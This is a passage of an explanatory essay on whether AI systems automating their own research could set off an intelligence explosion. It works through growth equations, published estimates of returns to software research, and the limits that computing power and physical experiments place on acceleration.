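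The American biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for the things that are one step away from what already exists. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a tail, but powered flight was more than one step away because no engine was light enough. Light petrol engines brought it within one step, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Kauffman thinks nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance. If he is right, counting combinations gives us a reason to expect more inventions but not a way to predict how fast they will come.

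### The growth equation

A simple equation shows what the speed depends on:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵐ

Here *A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, and *k* is a positive constant. The exponent *m* measures how strongly existing technology speeds up further progress. If the rate of invention is proportional to the number of possible pairs, *m* is about 2. If the useful share of pairs falls as the number of components rises, as in the teapot example, *m* is 1. If inventors can do only a fixed amount of testing, and this limits progress, *m* is 0.

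Growth is slower than exponential when *m* is below 1, and exponential when *m* is exactly 1. When *m* is above 1, the equation makes *A* infinite within a finite time. For *m* = 2, the solution is

*A* = *A*₀ / (1 − *kA*₀*t*)

where *A*₀ is the starting level. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kA*₀). The next table starts each kind of growth at *A* = 1 and 5% a year.

| Year | *m* = ½ | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
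|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.7 | no finite value |

For the first ten years the columns are hard to tell apart, so a short run of data is a poor guide to *m*.

Human population followed a curve like the last column for a very long time, probably because more people had more ideas, which helped to feed more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to population estimates from the previous 2,000 years, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was about 8.3 billion, because the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen as people had fewer children.

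The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives two general reasons why no real process follows such a curve to the end. First, *A* may have a ceiling, for example because an algorithm cannot be more efficient than the best possible one. Second, each round of improvement takes time. However large the improvements are, reaching infinity would require infinitely many rounds, so the length of each round would have to shrink towards zero.

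Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until computers become infinitely fast after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, because somebody has to make the new chips, computers are only 64 times as fast after four years as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, which is still about 4,000-fold growth each year. Growth can therefore be very fast even if infinite growth is impossible.

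The value of *m* also depends on the choice of units. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo scale, which would make *m* about 0. But Elo is logarithmic, so if we measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent instead, the same programs have improved exponentially, and *m* is 1. An estimate of *m* means little unless we measure *A* in a unit that matters for the next round of research.

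### Whether ideas get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", measured how much research it takes to keep technology advancing. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, research effort had to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

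These results seem weaker as evidence against accelerating growth when measured in doublings. The 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, or about five times for each doubling of effort. In the American economy as a whole, each doubling of effort produced only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

Economists often describe this with a fuller equation:

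d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

*R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. If researchers duplicate one another's work, *λ* is below 1, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. A positive *β* means ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, *m* is 1 − *β*, so growth is slower than exponential.

The result can change if AI does the research. Suppose *A* is the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and *m* becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the usual measure of returns to research, and in the long run it is the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of research effort.

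Chips had an *r* of about 5, but no explosion followed because chips did not do the research. Companies had to hire more people, and the number of engineers did not double each time the number of transistors did. Bloom and colleagues also counted spending on equipment as part of research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that *r* would be lower if only the number of researchers increased.

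### When AI does the research

Several groups have estimated *r* for software by comparing how fast the software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in a 2025 report for Forethought, and Davidson and Tom Houlden made another estimate. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied other kinds of AI in 2025. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists their results alongside his own.

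| Estimate by | Based on | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

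Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Most of these studies measured how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it uses finished models. That efficiency may improve at a different rate.

Tadepalli's own figure of 1.07 is the ratio of two growth rates. He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grows by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.07.

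He adds a second condition, because AI researchers are of limited use if people still have to do some of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress. An AI that can do more kinds of task, but no more work per computer, only spreads the same computers over more jobs. Growth accelerates indefinitely only if efficiency and the range of tasks both improve fast enough. In his central estimate, the range of tasks scores 3.45, well above the required 1. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, although he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Better data on efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, far more than data on anything else.

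Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated how fast progress might accelerate once AI does all the research. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *m* is 1.39. Each doubling of *A* then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

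That calculation depends on λ being 1.40, which is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead. In both cases, the software has to become hundreds or thousands of times better on the same computers, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

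The calculation also starts from full automation, which no company has reached. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

### Computing power and experiments

A more serious objection is that AIs doing research would need computers for their experiments as well as for themselves. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and gets opposite answers from different versions of its model. In the basic version, researchers can largely replace computing power. In a version where experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they can hardly replace it, and a huge AI workforce would spend most of its time waiting for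 results.

Tadepalli (2026) models an intermediate case in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, with software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With a fixed stock of computers, a thousand times as much labour would speed up progress about 45 times, but the formula also makes a self-sustaining explosion less likely. If the estimates in the table come from periods when labour and computing power grew together, labour alone would have only 55% of the effect, and even the highest central value would fall from 1.89 to 1.04.

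The same formula changes the estimate of how much AI has contributed to recent progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of the company's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more computers, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. METR warned that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

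Growing computing power may also have made *r* look too high, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example. A company's new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when it tests both on this year's larger computers, but only 2.5 times as efficient when it tests them on last year's computers. In this example, correcting for the bias would lower *r* by about a quarter, which is enough to bring an estimate of 1.2 down to 0.9. Davidson expects the real bias to be small, but most estimates are so close to 1 that even a small bias matters.

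In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities, and that computing power remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers use computing power to find and test better algorithms. Kaplan's account is good evidence that software can improve very quickly while the supply of computers is growing, but an explosion driven by software alone would have to continue without that growth.

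### Beyond software

Faster AI research could speed up other technologies even if *r* is below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, argues that the world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's capacity for mental work grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI does as much of this work as people do, total research effort would rise sharply, and a century of progress might take less than ten years.

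If research effort grew by 4% a year, the next century would contain roughly as much research as 1,240 years at today's level. Fitting that into ten years would take an average of 124 times today's effort, or the equivalent of more than a billion researchers. A billion is conceivable, because Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if AI systems became as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

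A billion AI researchers would greatly relax Weitzman's limit in fields where they could test ideas on a computer. In other fields they would still have to build prototypes, grow crops and treat patients, and adding researchers would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.
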